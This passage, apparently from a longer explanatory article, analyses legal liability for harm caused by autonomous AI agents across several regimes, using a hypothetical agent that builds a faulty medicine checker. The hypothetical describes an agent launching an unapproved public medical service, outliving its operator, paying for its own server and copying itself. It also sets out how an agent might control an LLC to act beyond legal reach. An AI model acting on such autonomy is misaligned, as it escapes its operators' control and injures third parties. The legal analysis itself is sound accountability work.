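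Blaming the software has not worked well so far. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The medicine checker's operator would have a somewhat better case than Air Canada, which had itself decided to have a chatbot answer questions about fares.

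### The companies that supplied the parts

The operator may have no money, so the man's lawyers would also consider a claim against the model developer. *Product liability* can make a company pay for injuries from a defective product even if the company was not negligent. In the United States, a product may be defective because of a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, but these categories fit a ladder better than a medicine checker.

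One difficulty is that courts have been reluctant to treat advice as a product. In 1991 an American appeals court rejected a product liability claim from two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The European Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021, in a case about a newspaper health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes.

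A program that works out an answer for each customer is more like a product than a newspaper column is, and the law is moving toward treating it as one. A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes the American case *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to go ahead after a teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so it is unknown whether the claim would have succeeded at trial.

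The man would also have to show which product was defective. The developer sold a general-purpose model, and the mistake was in a program the model wrote later, for a business the developer knew nothing about. According to UIC Law Library, software that changes after release doesn't fit the idea of a fixed design. To prove a design defect, claimants often have to describe a reasonable alternative. The man could propose a model that refuses to write medical software, but then hospitals would lose a useful tool.

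Some developers try to pass the risk on by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can settle who pays between the developer and the operator, but it normally can't stop the injured man from suing the developer, because he never agreed to it.

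The maker of the harness may be easier to hold responsible, because it decided whether the agent could open a public website without approval. A harness that requires approval for each new service would be cheap to build and almost as useful, so the man could point to it as a reasonable alternative. His claim would be weaker if the harness did require approval and the operator had switched that requirement off. If volunteers wrote the harness and gave it away, the new EU directive would not apply to them, since it excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

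A supplier can also be liable for acting on its clients' behalf. PYMNTS describes a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. A court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the software acted as the employers' agent, so Workday might be liable along with them. Those employers had decided to screen applicants, whereas the medicine checker's operator had not decided to offer medical advice.

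The hosting company has the best defence. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects companies that host other people's material. In the EU, a host loses its protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly to remove it. A complaint from the man could therefore protect later customers, but it probably wouldn't make the host pay his bill.

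### Liability without fault

Some activities, such as blasting with explosives, are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for any harm they cause, even if they took every reasonable precaution. This rule, called *strict liability*, goes further than product liability because the claimant doesn't have to identify a defect. If the law treated releasing an agent with an open mandate in the same way, the man would only have to prove that the operator's agent had caused his injury, not that someone had made a careless decision about a product nobody chose.

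The comparison with explosives doesn't fit most agents, since a mistake in a menu translation, for example, rarely hurts anyone. Legislators could limit the rule to agents that can open new services to the public without approval. Operators would then have a reason to keep requiring approval, though a few might give up useful services because they could not bear the risk.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach, in which companies would receive immunity from liability in exchange for safeguards such as outside audits and openness about their practices. This might prevent more accidents than lawsuits would, because companies that fear being sued have a reason to hide problems. But unless the scheme included a compensation fund, the man would have to pay his own hospital bill.

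### Could the agent be responsible?

The man can't sue the agent, because courts don't recognise software as a legal person. A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and it need not be human. A company is one. In the first half of the 2010s, the law professor Shawn Bayern worked out how software might use this fact without any change in the law. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, or *members*, are free to decide how to run it:

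1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which commits the company to do whatever the software decides.
3. The person withdraws. The company now has no members, but the agreement remains in force.

The software would still not be a legal person, but it would control one, through which it could own a server, hire staff or sign a lease. Maxwell imagined a less detailed version of this when he suggested that a StorJ program might order its own incorporation.

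The main objection is to the third step. Under the model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disagrees, and thinks courts would not read the statutes as allowing a company controlled only by software. As a fallback, Bayern suggests that two LLCs each become the other's only member before the people leave, so that both still have a member. No court seems to have ruled on either arrangement, and a judge could well reject both as a trick.

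In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned that companies controlled by software would do best at crime, where they have the greatest advantage over companies with human managers, because a court can't imprison an algorithm. He did not expect American states to prevent this, because they compete for company registrations and the fees they bring, and a state that investigated who controlled each company would lose business to the others.

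LoPucki argues more convincingly that such companies could exist than that they would do well. Banks normally want to identify a human who controls the company, as Mona's difficulties with BankID suggest. An agent can avoid banks by using only cryptocurrency, but it then has to find landlords, suppliers and customers who will also use cryptocurrency.

Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny it to things such as animals or bodies of water. These laws don't clearly prevent Bayern's arrangement, because the legal person in it is the LLC. An Ohio bill from 2025 would address the problem more directly by forbidding AI to own property or to serve as a company's director, officer or manager.

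A legal system can also hold someone responsible without making the software a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker summarises a proposal by Gervais and Nay, who call AI systems "phantom" agents because the systems affect people's rights but can't bear responsibility. Gervais and Nay would attribute a system's conduct to identifiable people or institutions, which might include its developers, deployers, integrators and users. In the medicine case, a court would still have to divide the $60,000 among them.

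### When the operator has gone

Suppose the operator died a year ago, and the agent has been paying for its own server since then. It has rewritten its code several times and started copies of itself, one of which built the medicine checker. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that the more an agent changes, the harder it is to trace a harmful act to a particular person.

The paper considers giving such an agent a limited legal personality for practical reasons, without human-like rights. A court could then fine the agent, order it to stop or make it pay compensation, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond (money set aside in advance to pay claims). The danger is that people would use the agent to avoid liability themselves. For example, an operator who wanted to sell risky medical advice could launch an agent to do it and leave the agent legally responsible.

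The paper therefore favors letting courts freeze or seize the agent's funds while keeping people liable for the harm if they materially helped to deploy the agent or benefited from it, especially if required safeguards were missing. How the agent shares its income would then matter a great deal. If each copy pays the developer part of its surplus, the man can follow the payments to someone who benefited, but if each copy keeps everything, he may find only a wallet containing a few hundred dollars.

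Even the money in the machine's wallet may be difficult to seize. If the wallet holds bitcoin, no issuer can freeze it, and a court order has no effect on software when nobody else holds its secret key. The threat of liability also does not deter everyone. The paper expects some people to launch agents anonymously, as an experiment or out of malice. It recommends that governments also act before any harm occurs, for example by watching for programs that automatically rent large amounts of computing and by requiring proof that a human is behind sensitive transactions.

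The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of Congress announced in September 2026, would help find the people responsible. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act covers agents as AI systems, not as a separate category, and places further duties on the developers of the general-purpose models inside them. Its most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems, a classification that depends largely on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider had in mind.

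This test is hard to apply to an agent that chooses its own products. The harness maker intended to supply a general assistant and the operator intended to make money, but no person intended to offer medical advice. Under the Act, a company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. A regulator would probably treat the operator as having done this, though the Act's drafters seem to have assumed that a person would change the system's purpose.

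In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws. Software that advises patients on treatment can count as a medical device, so the medicine checker would probably come under the later date. The medical device rules already apply, and they require a person or company to act as the manufacturer. The AI Act gives the man no right to compensation, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive in 2025, so he would have to rely on product liability or national law.

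Congress has several liability bills before it but has passed none. The most ambitious is the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence). Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the proposal as a minimum that states could add to. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

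This might help the injured man, because he would no longer have to show that the developer had been careless or had foreseen a medicine checker. But a court would have to decide whether selling him a faulty service was an action "against" him, a word that better fits a break-in. Also, most of the bill's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

Other proposals are narrower:

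- The AI LEAD Act, from September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that a company using the AI could be liable if it made substantial changes or deliberately misused the system, but could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent.
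- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from October 2026, concerns only hacking. As MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes it, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be liable for lacking reasonable safeguards if it knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

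Official guidance on agents has appeared faster than legislation. Singapore published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance, make particular people accountable for it, and decide which actions need human approval. In the same month, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, stressed that organisations remain responsible for how their agents handle personal data. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British consumer law, says in its guidance that a business is responsible for its AI agents much as it is for its employees. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on voluntary standards for agents in February.

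All of this assumes that an organisation knows what its agent is for. An operator who limited the agent's access in advance, as Singapore advises, would have prevented the man's injury but also narrowed the agent's mandate.

### Entering a website against its owner's wishes

The agent might have built the checker by copying brand names from a pharmacy website that bans bots. The leading American case on whether agents may use sites that ban them is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI out of the store, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

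The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on 4 August. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains how Comet's design affected the ruling. Comet runs on the user's computer and sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the assistant. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It ruled out the assistant because it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to the opinion quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The judges declined to decide whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as in tort.

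The medicine agent differs from Comet because it runs on a rented server that contacts the pharmacy directly, and because nobody told it to go there. If it is a tool, the operator is probably the one using it, but the hacking law applies only to intentional access. Minnesota Lawyer reports that no court has decided how to judge intent when a program causes an intrusion by itself.

Website owners can also rely on their terms of service. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling did not affect Amazon's power to set terms for its users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that relying on terms could expose ordinary people to legal trouble on any site whose terms they haven't checked. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a site owner who has made its wishes clear. When an agent clicks "accept", it isn't obvious who has agreed to the terms,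 and Frankfurt Kurnit regards it as unsettled whether the consumer has received proper notice.

Amazon has since relied more on contract terms. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). That weekend Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions its customers have accepted. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords.

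On 1 December a federal judge in California dismissed some of Amazon's claims against Perplexity but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

### Keeping a legal person behind the agent

Most businesses that agents run today have a company behind them. Andon Labs, for example, employs the staff of Luna's shop and holds its lease, so an employee with a wage claim or a customer who slips on a wet floor knows whom to sue. This arrangement is partly necessary because landlords and tax offices insist on dealing with a legal person, but it also means nobody has to settle whether an agent can be responsible for anything.

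Liability works only if the company can pay. The medicine agent's operator could have put the agent in an LLC that owned nothing but the original $1,000. Courts sometimes let claimants reach the owner's personal assets, usually when the owner has abused the company form, but the company's lack of money is rarely enough by itself. The man might win his case and collect less than 2% of his $60,000.

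Compulsory insurance would close much of this gap. If one such business in a thousand injured someone this badly each year, the premium would have to be at least $60 a year to cover the claims. But the insurer would have to set the premium before anyone knew whether the agent would sell greeting cards or medical advice, so it would probably require a list of permitted services or a person's approval for each new one.
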